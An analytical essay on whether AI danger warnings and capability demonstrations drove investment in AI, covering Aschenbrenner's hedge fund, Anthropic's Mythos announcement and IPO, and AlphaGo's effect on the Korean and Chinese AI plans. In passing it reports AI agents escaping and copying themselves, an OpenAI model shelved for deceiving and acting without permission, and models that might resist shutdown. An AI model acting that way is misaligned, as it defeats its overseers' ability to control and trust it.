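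Investors showed little sign of buying that insurance on 23 February. Traditional safe havens rose. Shares in makers of household goods gained 1.5%, healthcare shares 1.2% and gold 3.4%, and government bonds rose too. Computer hardware and networking shares were weak, according to Business Standard, and PBS reported growing worry that Alphabet and Amazon would never earn back what they were spending on Nvidia's chips.

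One day is a poor test of a theory about valuations that built up over years, but it weighs against the idea that Citrini's warning advertised AI to investors. There is also no sign that the essay slowed construction, since the technology giants' spending plans for 2026 were higher in April than in January.

### A forecast with a fund attached

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. He said the real reason was his memo criticising the company's security. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, on his own website.

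Language models had improved steadily as companies trained them with more data and computing power. Aschenbrenner's central forecast was that if this trend continued, AGI would arrive within years and superintelligence soon after. He warned that people might lose control of such systems and that China might steal them or build them first, and he wanted the American government to treat AGI as a matter of national security. The essay is only partly a risk argument, because its main claims concern how soon AGI would come and who should have it.

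The essay also told readers there was money to be made. Raconteur's *Meet the new hedge fund bankrolling AI data centres* quotes his prediction that AI would become the largest source of revenue for America's biggest corporations. He compared his position to that of the few people who understood in early 2020 how fast COVID would spread and could profit by betting against the stock market. In a podcast interview released with the essay, he said investors might make a hundred times their money if the market came to believe in AGI.

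His hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, began trading later that year. According to an October 2025 profile of him in Fortune, the fund's first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

### What investors put in

Most of the fund's growth was trading profit rather than money attracted by the writing. Only the amount that investors put in can measure how much the writing persuaded them.

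Sources disagree on how much money the fund started with. Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter* (2026), a hostile article that draws on the fund's November 2026 letter to investors, gives a little over $100 million, while aktiencheck.de's *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* gives about $225 million. By the summer of 2025 the fund managed $1.5 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*. It had just over $4 billion at the start of 2026 and almost ten times that six months later.

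The returns for each period can be used to estimate the new money. The fund gained 47% in the first half of 2025 and 193% over the whole year, so it must have roughly doubled in the second half. The $1.5 billion would have grown to about $3 billion by December. The remaining $1 billion must have come from investors, who might have added all of it just before the end of the year, or added $500 million in July that then doubled. The same reasoning gives a range for the first half.

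| Period | Fund's assets at the end | Return | Estimated new money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, late 2024 | – | – | $0.1–0.2 billion |
| First half of 2025 | $1.5 billion | +47% | $0.8–1.4 billion |
| Second half of 2025 | $4 billion | about +100% | $0.5–1 billion |
| First half of 2026 | about $40 billion | +439% | about $3.6 billion |

The 2026 estimate is based on the letter's statement, as reported by Freedom Bunker, that about 90% of that half-year's growth was profit. The 439% return gives nearly the same estimate, $3.4 billion, if the money arrived in January. All these figures are rough because they ignore withdrawals and assume that the published returns apply to everything the firm managed.

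Investors therefore put in about $5–6 billion, around a seventh of the fund's value at its peak. That is less than 2% of the private AI investment that Stanford counts for 2025 alone. More than half of the investors' money came in 2026, after the fund had almost tripled its clients' money in a year, and returns like that attract investors regardless of what the manager has written. The essay's influence is clearest at the launch, when Aschenbrenner had no professional investing experience or track record. Investors then put in at most a few hundred million dollars.

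Some of Leopold Aschenbrenner's early backers knew of him before he published *Situational Awareness*. Patrick Collison reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman got in touch after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. Investors also had other AI funds to choose from. Raconteur mentions two other managers, Value Aligned Research Advisors and Point72, whose AI funds had raised billions. Without the essay, some of the same money would probably have reached similar companies through those funds.

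The fund lost 67% of its value in July 2026, when AI shares fell sharply. It had borrowed to increase its bets. According to Mint, its holdings in the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Kioxia lost 55–65%, while software companies it had bet against rose by as much as 50%. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and at the end of the month the fund sold about $16 billion of shares in one block. *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* in The Straits Times reports that most of them went to Citadel, a hedge fund firm. Because of its earlier gains, the fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September, but a client who joined at the end of June had lost nearly two-thirds of their investment.

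Less than a week before the sale, a letter to clients called it "a particularly good time to add funds", according to Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026). The fund has not accepted new money since the collapse.

### Buying shares and paying for data centres

Most of the money investors gave Aschenbrenner didn't pay for AI either, because his fund mainly traded listed shares, which brings the companies no new money. According to Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, the fund's largest holding at the end of 2025 was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. Its other holdings included the cloud company CoreWeave and several Bitcoin miners that were converting their sites to AI work.

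The fund also owned less stock than its filings suggest. Blarkad's *Situational Awareness LP*, which collects the filings, shows $13.7 billion of disclosed US positions in March 2026. About 72% of that was options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. The filings count options at the value of the shares they cover rather than what the fund paid for them. Ordinary shares came to $3.8 billion. Investors trade options with each other, so a company receives nothing when someone trades an option on its shares.

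The fund's private investments include Anthropic and MatX, a start-up designing AI chips. Money invested in a private funding round normally goes to the company itself. The fund bought into Anthropic in a $3.5 billion round in early 2025, when the company was worth about $60 billion. The size of its stake isn't public, but the round had other investors, and the fund had no more than about $1.5 billion in total by mid-2025.

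A higher share price can still help a company raise money, especially a small one that depends on outside finance. Hindustan Times reports that shares in Sharon, a little-known provider of computing power, rose by more than 50% after Aschenbrenner praised it in the November 2026 letter. This is unusually direct evidence that his writing can move a share price, and it came four months after the fund collapsed. If Sharon sells new shares at the higher price, he will have helped to pay for data centres without giving the company any money himself.

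The fund's collapse also didn't take money away from the companies whose shares it sold. A 65% loss on $40 billion is $26 billion, but those companies kept everything they had already raised.

### What persuaded the fund's clients

The two investors who have explained their decisions talk about insight and profit, and neither is quoted as mentioning catastrophe. Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor who put in his own money and later advised the fund, told Fortune that he found the essay "provocative" and was struck that its author was an insider with a bold strategy. He thought the fund proved itself in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed investors and Aschenbrenner bought shares that others were selling. Another client, who runs a hedge fund, remembered Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI would affect the economy so widely that only the largest public markets offered enough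 ways to profit from it.

Their accounts have weaknesses, because they spoke to a journalist when the fund was doing well and the four founding backers' own reasons aren't on record. But the institutions that joined later make fear an even less likely motive. One was the trading firm Jane Street, which Fortune (2026) reports lost roughly $15 billion in July 2026, partly through its stake in the fund.

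Some people who worry about AI risk told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement thought that a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital" to the race his essay described. The danger may also have helped him indirectly. It gave the essay urgency and won him readers in Washington, and his time on a safety team made him look like he was reporting what he had seen rather than selling something.

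By November 2026 the fund was including the danger of AI in its investment calculations. The 167-page letter warned of AI agents that might escape, steal bitcoin and rent servers to copy themselves. It gave a 10% chance that governments would shut AI down after a catastrophe, in which case shares could fall by 80%. That risk lowers a portfolio's expected value by 8% (10% of 80%), which was a reason to pay less for AI shares. Aschenbrenner still recommended buying because he expected much larger gains, including more than $1 trillion of yearly revenue for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2027.

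The profit thesis is therefore the argument most likely to have persuaded his clients, and it depended on the forecast of capability. An AI governance expert told Fortune that this forecast was already "common wisdom" inside the leading labs. It also relied on demonstrations, because Aschenbrenner drew his trend lines through models that companies had already built. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with him at OpenAI, thought the essay made a case that even after ChatGPT the world had not come close to "pricing in" what was coming. Investors had all seen ChatGPT, but Aschenbrenner gave them a reason to think that its successors would be worth far more than market prices implied, and a list of companies to invest in.

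## Whether danger warnings help AI companies raise money

Aschenbrenner won his clients over mainly with a forecast of profit. Many critics of the AI companies think a warning can do the same job. Their argument has three premises:

- A warning of catastrophe tells investors that the company's technology is extremely powerful.
- Investors who believe this will pay more for a stake in the company.
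- The company gains more than the warning costs it in regulation and lost trust.

Critics mostly defend the link between danger and power and take the rest of the argument for granted. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that the warning could be both sincere and a marketing stunt, because a technology able to wipe out civilisation can surely "handle some work emails". The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* (2026) is harsher, calling the choice between immense wealth and extinction "a cynical misdirection". The idea is older than the AI boom, since Belshaw traces Doctorow's use of Vinsel's word "criti-hype"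 to a post from 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released.

A warning might also help by making a company look honest. In the Straits Times column *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Parmy Olson cites studies going back to the 1940s which found that admitting a weakness makes an argument more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people. That would work even on an investor who thought the danger was nonsense. But these findings may not apply to AI fundraising, because saying a product might end the world is far more extreme than a usual admission of weakness, and it is harder to get someone to invest than to persuade them of an argument.

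Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue that extinction is a convenient thing to warn about, because profits continue if AI stays under control and nobody will care about profits if it doesn't. This overlooks what governments might do before AI gets out of control. If a warning persuaded an investor of the shutdown risk in Aschenbrenner's November letter, the investor would value AI shares 8% lower. The warning would then have to raise the shares' value by almost 9% in some other way to offset that loss.

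Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to encourage regulation and control its content, which would let them keep competitors out (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026). This could make the leading labs more valuable, but only if governments write the rules the labs want.

### Motive and effect

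Critics often don't distinguish the claim that executives warn of danger in order to raise money from the claim that the warnings raise money whatever the motive. Serazio avoids this by calling the warnings part of the sale, "intentional or not". Prospect suggests that the industry's leaders may have come to believe their own myth.

Bostrom and Altman were both warning about AI before OpenAI existed, which makes it harder to believe that they invented the danger to sell shares. But the motive behind a warning doesn't determine whether it attracts investors.

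Musk's early donations to OpenAI are the clearest documented case of warnings about AI's dangers raising money. But he gave because he was afraid of AI, not because he saw the danger as a sign of future profit, as the sales-pitch argument assumes investors do.

Most heads of the largest technology companies have played down the risk of extinction from AI, though they would have good reason to warn of it if doing so reliably attracted investors. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called it overhyped, and Huang dismisses doomsday scenarios as unfounded. Nvidia's market value still grew about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release. However, these companies had large profits of their own, so they had less need than a start-up to impress outside investors.

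Altman's record is better evidence because OpenAI did need outside money. By late 2023 he was saying he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" didn't mention the possibility. OpenAI raised its $40 billion round in March 2025. His earlier warnings might have made the company famous, but he evidently didn't think he had to keep repeating them to raise much larger sums.

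### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI said GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, and five months later Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. The timing is consistent with the argument that danger warnings attract investors. But Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued for the deal because Microsoft had fallen behind Google, and nobody in the published emails gave AI danger as a reason to invest.

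Nadella testified that the GPT research attracted him, so GPT-2 may have mattered because of what it could do. Olson thinks that withholding it only made people more curious about OpenAI. That curiosity could have helped with other investors, but Microsoft's executives had been dealing directly with the lab for three years and didn't need a news story to notice it.

Claude Mythos Preview is a better case for the critics. In April 2026 Anthropic said the model could find flaws in a wide range of operating systems, browsers and other software, including some unknown to the makers. It called the model too dangerous for general release and gave access to a few vetted companies, such as Apple and Amazon. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported in December that a funding round then under way valued Anthropic at $300 billion. Particle.news' *Anthropic Files Confidential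 S‑1, Opening Path to a Possible Trillion‑Dollar IPO* reports that a $65 billion round raised the valuation to about $965 billion. That round closed in May, the month after the warning.

Anthropic's sales grew even faster than its valuation. The table compares them at three dates, the last of which is when the company went public in November. The final column shows the company's value per dollar of yearly sales, calculated as four times quarterly revenue.

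| Date | Valuation | Quarterly revenue | Price per dollar of yearly sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $300 billion | about $2.1 billion | $36 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | about $11.5 billion | $21 |
| November 2026 | about $1,500 billion | $17.0 billion | $22 |

The December revenue is approximate because it is Anthropic's sales for all of 2025 minus those for the first nine months. The November row uses the third quarter because the fourth hadn't ended. If sales were still growing, the final figure should be lower than $22.

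Investors therefore paid less per dollar of sales after the Mythos announcement than before it. The ratio of valuation to sales often falls as a young company grows, so the warning could still have had some effect. But revenue growth can explain the higher valuation without it. According to Martin Cid Magazine, Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, which ended before the announcement, was $4.8 billion, more than in all of 2025. The magazine attributes much of the growth to businesses and programmers using Claude to write code.

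Any remaining effect could come from the warning or from the model's abilities, and the two are hard to separate. Anthropic's evidence that Mythos was dangerous was the list of flaws the model had found, which also showed how good it was at analysing software. Restricting access to the model also kept most outsiders from checking this evidence. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing investors the same test results with and without a warning and asking what they would pay for the company.

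### The market's reaction in September 2026

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Altman and Musk endorsed it over the weekend. *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026) reported that on Monday Nvidia closed 3.3% lower and the chip maker AMD lost 4%. Some of the biggest chip buyers did better. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that by late morning Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon was down 1.6%.

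Luria told her that the split arose because, if AI progress slows, the technology giants can stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already have, while their suppliers lose orders. Shares in the software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday also rose. International Business Times' *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors* links this to hopes that slower progress would give them more time before AI agents threatened their business. Both explanations assume that investors were reacting to the proposed slowdown. If investors had taken the essay mainly as news of AI's power, chip makers' shares should have risen and software companies' shares should have fallen.

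Other news could have moved prices that day. Oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. But all three would tend to hurt most technology shares, so they explain the general decline better than they explain why chip makers' shares performed differently from their customers'.

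Chip makers' share prices are weak evidence of whether the warning helped Anthropic itself, which wasn't yet listed. Alphabet and Amazon owned large stakes in Anthropic, but their shares moved in opposite directions, and even a big change in its value would have been small compared with the value of their other businesses. SoftBank is a closer substitute for a lab because it owns about 13% of OpenAI. Its shares fell 11%, but they are very volatile. EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026) reports that they fell by as much as 16.58% on 20 November, during a general decline in technology shares.

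Altman told Fortune around the same time that it was an "ill-advised moment" to take OpenAI public, and that the company wouldn't list in 2026. If he had thought alarm raised OpenAI's share price, he would have had less reason to wait, though high interest rates or the state of the company might also have deterred him. The Chinese lab Z.AI raised $5 billion that weekend, so investors were still funding AI.

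Nvidia was reportedly discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic on the day Nvidia's shares fell. By November, both Nvidia and AMD had joined a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares alongside the flotation, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). They could have invested without being impressed by the essay, because Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which gave chip companies a strong commercial reason to keep it well funded.

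Some of that autumn's warnings were poor advertisements. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Serazio's joke about work emails doesn't fit Astra, because few people would trust it with their inbox. Cancelling a release also costs more than publishing an essay, so it is better evidence that the concern was sincere. OpenAI's earlier pause in training cost less, since the company soon resumed. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times he expected no material slowdown.

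### What Anthropic told the buyers of its shares

The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing warned potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the company's models might resist being shut down. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the section on risks took up 93 of 335 pages. The risk section for SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, was 38 pages long when it listed in June.

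The 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing are weak evidence that the company warns of danger to attract investors. The law requires companies to disclose their risks, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that long lists are common. Warnings in a prospectus also protect the company, because they make it harder for shareholders to claim after a disaster that they weren't told of the risk. One listed risk, that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than any insurer would cover, is a reason for investors to pay less for the shares.

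Anthropic seems to have given danger little emphasis when it addressed investors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded after a close reading that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger "quite a lot" and tried to sound like a normal company. He takes the danger seriously, so he may have wanted more than any prospectus would contain. But Amodei's video for investors also focused mainly on the benefits. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes him as promising "an age of miracles" if the company did things right, though he added that it had to manage the risks carefully. The draft prospectus described safety work as expensive and its returns as unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

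Amodei thinks safety is good for business, but his reason conflicts with the argument that danger warnings are a sales pitch. He told Fortune in 2025 that companies want models they can easily control and understand. By that reasoning, customers pay for Claude because it is less dangerous than the alternatives.

In its offering, Anthropic sold shares above the planned price range and increased their number from 825 million to 980 million. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' share awards, which was still less than the $2 trillion mentioned in reports in late September and early October. The higher estimate was still circulating weeks after Amodei's essay, so the essay probably didn't cause the drop. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the AI rally had since weakened because investors were worried about capital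 spending and demand. Buyers paid about the same per dollar of sales as in May, even though Anthropic's warnings had become much louder.

Moran quotes an investor, Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors, who expected Anthropic to win "a large slice of the opportunity". On the day of the listing, Amodei repeated his promise to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe, but this came too late to affect the offer price.

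Anthropic's reputation for caution has disadvantages too. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could make some investors value the shares less. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the prospectus came out, but said the details could move the score anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, so it could fall much further than it could rise. Warnings can also create legal trouble. A group of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, and a company's own statements about danger are an obvious way to show that it knew.

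### How share returns relate to AI-risk news

Many things affect a company's value after a single announcement, so a study of many years of news might give better evidence. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) examined 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and found 7,787 that contained both an AI term and a word such as "danger" or "threat". A statistical model sorted these into 18 topics based on which words tended to appear together. Shen dropped four topics that had little to do with AI risk and matched the other 14 to a list of seven categories of harm. This gave her a daily measure of news in each category with at least one matching topic.

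She then estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in each kind of news. Investors "price" a risk if they demand a higher average return for holding shares exposed to it. She found reliable evidence of this only for the measure labelled "misinformation". After adjustment for common patterns in returns, shares that rose most with this measure beat those that rose least by 0.49–0.57% a month, or roughly 6–7% a year. News about privacy and security, malicious use, and social and environmental harm showed no reliable effect.

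The label "misinformation" is misleading, because the measure's largest peaks came from news about AI policy, such as the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen thinks such news made future rules clearer. Investors want extra return for holding shares that gain from clearer rules, because those shares lose value when rules become more uncertain.

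The study can't show how investors respond to warnings of extinction. Such warnings would belong mainly in a category covering the safety and failures of AI systems, but no topic matched that category closely enough to produce a daily measure. Some of the articles were about extinction, including one on a "Godfather of AI" who remained worried about it, but the method mixed them with other news. The study also covered only publicly listed companies, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic.

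Shen found that the shares most sensitive to policy news tended to belong to companies that invest heavily. When investors demand a higher return from such a company, they pay less for its shares, so it raises less from each new share it sells. A warning that convinces investors that AI is powerful could therefore still make data centres more expensive to finance if it also leaves them unsure what governments will do.

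## AlphaGo and the government AI plans of 2016 and 2017

Governments fund AI too, and they usually publish their reasons. In an official paper, a government can cite a capability demonstration, the danger of catastrophe or a rival state's progress as a reason to fund AI development, fund safety research or restrict what people may build. Many papers combine several of these. SPRI, a South Korean software policy institute, summarised the American government's research plan of October 2016 as seven strategies, including long-term investment in AI research and the safety of AI systems.

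If risk arguments led governments directly to invest in AI, some official papers should cite the risk of catastrophe and then announce funding for AI development. If capability demonstrations led them to invest, the papers should cite the demonstrations instead, or at least have been published soon after them.

A government may choose its stated reasons for effect. A minister who wants a budget will naturally mention an event the country has just watched on television, even if her officials wrote most of the plan the year before. Another government may leave out an event because it was humiliating. Dates and budgets are therefore a useful check on what officials say.

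AlphaGo's victories might have caused a government AI plan that nobody would otherwise have written, or brought forward one that officials were already preparing. They might also have only helped officials promote a plan that would have appeared at the same time anyway. In that case, the victories had no effect on spending unless the publicity won the plan a bigger budget.

### South Korea's trillion won

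AlphaGo played the last of its five games against Lee Sedol in Seoul on 15 March 2016. Two days later, President Park Geun-hye told a meeting of officials and experts that the match had been a wake-up call. HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* describes the meeting as "hastily-arranged". The government announced the same day that it would spend 1 trillion won, about $840 million, on the country's AI industry by 2020. Six large companies, including Samsung, Hyundai and the web portal Naver, agreed to join a new research centre.

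South Korea was in shock. South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* recalls a headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI, and a Go correspondent who said that many people drank alcohol on the night of a defeat. But Park had ordinary economic aims. She wanted faster innovation, new industries and new jobs at a time when 12.5% of young people were out of work. Under the scheme above, South Korea cited a demonstration and funded development, and the reports of the announcement mention no danger of catastrophe. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the strategy as a response to "soaring public attention".

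Policy work on AI had started before the match. 오, 윤 and colleagues (2015), at a state research institute, spent the four months to mid-December 2015 on the proposals in *인공지능 분야 국가경쟁력 제고 및 사업화 혁신 방안*, written for the national science advisory council, to make South Korea more competitive in AI. In mid-March 2016, ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* reported that the government was "speeding things up" and planned a task force and research institutes devoted to AI. It connected this with AlphaGo, but also with talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos that January.

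The government could not have designed a spending programme running to 2020 and signed up six companies in two days, so the match probably brought the announcement forward and made it more prominent. Park also announced a council to overhaul all of the country's research and development, a much wider reform than a Go program could have inspired by itself.

Most of the trillion won wasn't new money, based on figures in *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a 2016 analysis by Lee Dong-wook, a researcher at the state institute that helps plan South Korea's science spending. The government had already budgeted 135.2 billion won for AI research in 2016. If that budget grew as expected, it would total about 744 billion won over the five years to 2020, leaving roughly 260 billion won (about $220 million) of additional money. These are projections, and actual spending may have differed.

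Even the extra 260 billion won can be attributed entirely to the match only if the government would not have increased funding without it. Spread evenly over 2017 to 2020, the increase comes to 65 billion won a year. If the government would otherwise have announced the same yearly increase twelve months later, the match added one year's worth, or about $55 million.

Other announcements make the total harder to determine. Korea JoongAng Daily's *The AI economy* says the science ministry pledged 30 billion won for AI research after the match. In August the government chose AI as one of five "growth engines" and approved an AI project worth 768 billion won, which may overlap with the trillion announced in March. The largest of these official figures is more than thirty times the smallest.

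Machine learning, the field that produced AlphaGo, received only 2.9 billion won in 2016, about 2% of the existing budget, while brain science received 47.6 billion. Among areas of application, medicine received the largest share. 이 recommended spending more of the new money on machine learning, but also reported fierce competition for grants and cases of people relabeling existing projects as AI. Some of the new money may therefore have paid for work that had little to do with AI, and hardly any of it was invested in AGI.

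Japan made a similar announcement four weeks after the match. On 12 April 2016, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe said he would create a council on AI strategy, and it first met six days later. AlphaGo may have hurried Abe along, but the Cabinet Office's *３省連携に関連した取組状況の概要説明* shows that the government's science council had already asked in December 2015, three months before the match, for somebody to oversee the AI work of three separate ministries. Abe's new council did that job.

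### Who called AlphaGo a Sputnik moment

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many writers say AlphaGo gave China a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957 and led their government to spend far more on space and military technology.

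Much of the support for this claim comes from one newspaper report. When the plan came out, two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI spoke to The New York Times. Quartz reported them as saying that the Go defeats "played a role" in China's ambitions. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) cited the same report for its claim that the Go debacle had led China to a Sputnik moment. By August, an article carried by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had reported the professors as saying that the games "galvanized the country's politicians to invest". CNAS (2017) adds that the two had helped to shape the plan.

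The most careful of these accounts is *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), by Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford who translated many Chinese policy documents. It calls AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol "one turning point" in China's view of AI. But like the others, it cites the Times for the claim that the match made officials reconsider their strategy immediately, so several publications rely on statements by the same two people. They may well have known what officials were thinking, since they worked on the plan. But they were also experts in a field that was about to receive a great deal of attention, and they may have exaggerated the match's effect because a national awakening made a better story than committee work.

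Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who used to run Google's business in China, made the claim independently and did much to spread it. In the passage the Asia Society published, he describes looking out of his office window in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, during AlphaGo's match against the Chinese champion Ke Jie. He writes that "to people here" the victories were a challenge and an inspiration. The people in Zhongguancun are mostly founders, engineers and investors like him. His account is good evidence of their mood, and DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) also describes a surge of private investment and showmanship in Chinese AI that summer. But Lee's account is much weaker evidence of why the State Council acted.

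People who compare AlphaGo to Sputnik don't agree on which match they mean. Ding means the defeat of Lee Sedol in March 2016, while South China Morning Post's *'Made in China 2025'* applies "Sputnik-like moment" to Ke Jie's 3–0 loss in May 2017. The difference matters because Chinese officials did most of their visible work on AI policy between the two matches.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The Pentagon announces a new technology strategy, and China's military responds by investing more in AI |
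| 2015 | China adopts "Internet Plus", a policy for spreading digital technology through the economy |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Chinese military thinkers hold a workshop on the match |
| May 2016 | China publishes a three-year AI plan under Internet Plus |
| July 2016 | China announces 15 science "megaprojects", none of them for AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes two reports on AI |
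| February 2017 | "AI 2.0" becomes the 16th megaproject, and China's economic planners agree to fund a national deep-learning laboratory led by the search company Baidu |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| 8 July 2017 | Officials complete the New Generation plan |
| 20 July 2017 | The State Council releases it |

### Testing the claim against the dates

Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have caused the plan. Officials finished the text only about six weeks after the match, and it covers subjects from brain-inspired computing to fish farming, sets targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and assigns work to several parts of the government. The decisions of February 2017 show that AI was already a national priority by then. *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, in the *South China Morning Post*, answered "Perhaps" to the question of whether the two-month gap between the match and the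 plan's release was a coincidence.

The match might still have helped officials win support for the plan, but not from the general public. The authorities blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's games, which they are unlikely to have done if they wanted to use his defeat to rally the country.

Lee Sedol's defeat is a much better candidate. It left sixteen months for a policy to develop, and there is evidence from the time. The workshop in April 2016 brought together people from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, to discuss the match's implications for command and decision-making in war. Ding also reports that Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu rose more sharply after the victory than at any other time that year. The workshop is the better evidence because it shows that people inside the state took the demonstration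 seriously within weeks, and it doesn't rely on recollections given to a journalist a year later. It doesn't show that the participants obtained any money as a result.

China's megaprojects, which are large state research programmes, are some evidence against the claim that the AlphaGo match in March 2016 immediately alarmed China's leaders as Sputnik had alarmed Washington. The 15 megaprojects announced that July included quantum communication, cybersecurity and neuroscience, but not AI. The list may have been almost complete before the match. Still, the government did not add AI until the following February, when it included a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering called "Artificial Intelligence 2.0".

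The White House reports came out in between. According to Ding, some analysts have noticed similarities between them and the Chinese plan, which suggests that the plan's drafters knew the reports well. Baidu searches about AI also jumped when the first reports appeared. Ding considers American influence a reasonable hypothesis but warns against "mirror-imaging", or assuming that other countries react to events as one's own would. The Chinese plan gives the hypothesis some support, since it says that the major developed countries are adopting AI strategies and trying to seize the initiative, and that China must do the same.

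Other parts of the policy are older than AlphaGo. The May 2016 plan, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (translated by CSET at Georgetown University), states in its opening sentence that officials wrote it to carry out the State Council's Internet Plus policy of 2015. Its timing, only ten weeks after Lee Sedol's defeat, would otherwise fit the Sputnik story. Ding traces the megaprojects and the wish for home-grown technology further back, to a 2006 science plan. He lists the belief that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan among the myths he wants to correct.

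The evidence therefore fits a modest version of the Sputnik claim. Even without AlphaGo, China would very probably have had a national AI policy in the late 2010s because of its economic programme, military interest in AI and the American example. The match with Lee Sedol may have brought the plan forward, or raised AI above the other technologies competing for the leadership's attention. The public record does not show how many months earlier the plan came, if any, or how much money depended on the match.

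### What the Chinese plan says

The plan's full text, translated into English in *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), never mentions Go or AlphaGo. It justifies the plan by international competition, national security and the need for a new source of economic growth, and adds that AI could help with an ageing population and social stability. Wang Zhigang, a vice minister of science, gave the official explanation two days after the release. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reports that he called the plan a major step in the country's strategy of development through innovation. Ding, too, considers economic benefit the main immediate motive.

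The lack of any reference to Go is weak evidence that AlphaGo didn't matter. Censors had just blocked live broadcasts of the Ke Jie match, and the cabinet was unlikely to dwell on the match in a paper announcing that China would lead the world.

The absence of any mention of catastrophe is more informative, because the plan discusses other dangers freely. It predicts that AI will disrupt employment, privacy, law and international relations, and calls for development to stay "safe, reliable, and controllable". Its closest reference to machines escaping human control is a phrase about studying "robot alienation and safety supervision" with other countries. If fear of such machines had been a reason for the investment, the drafters could have said so in the passage on risks without embarrassment.

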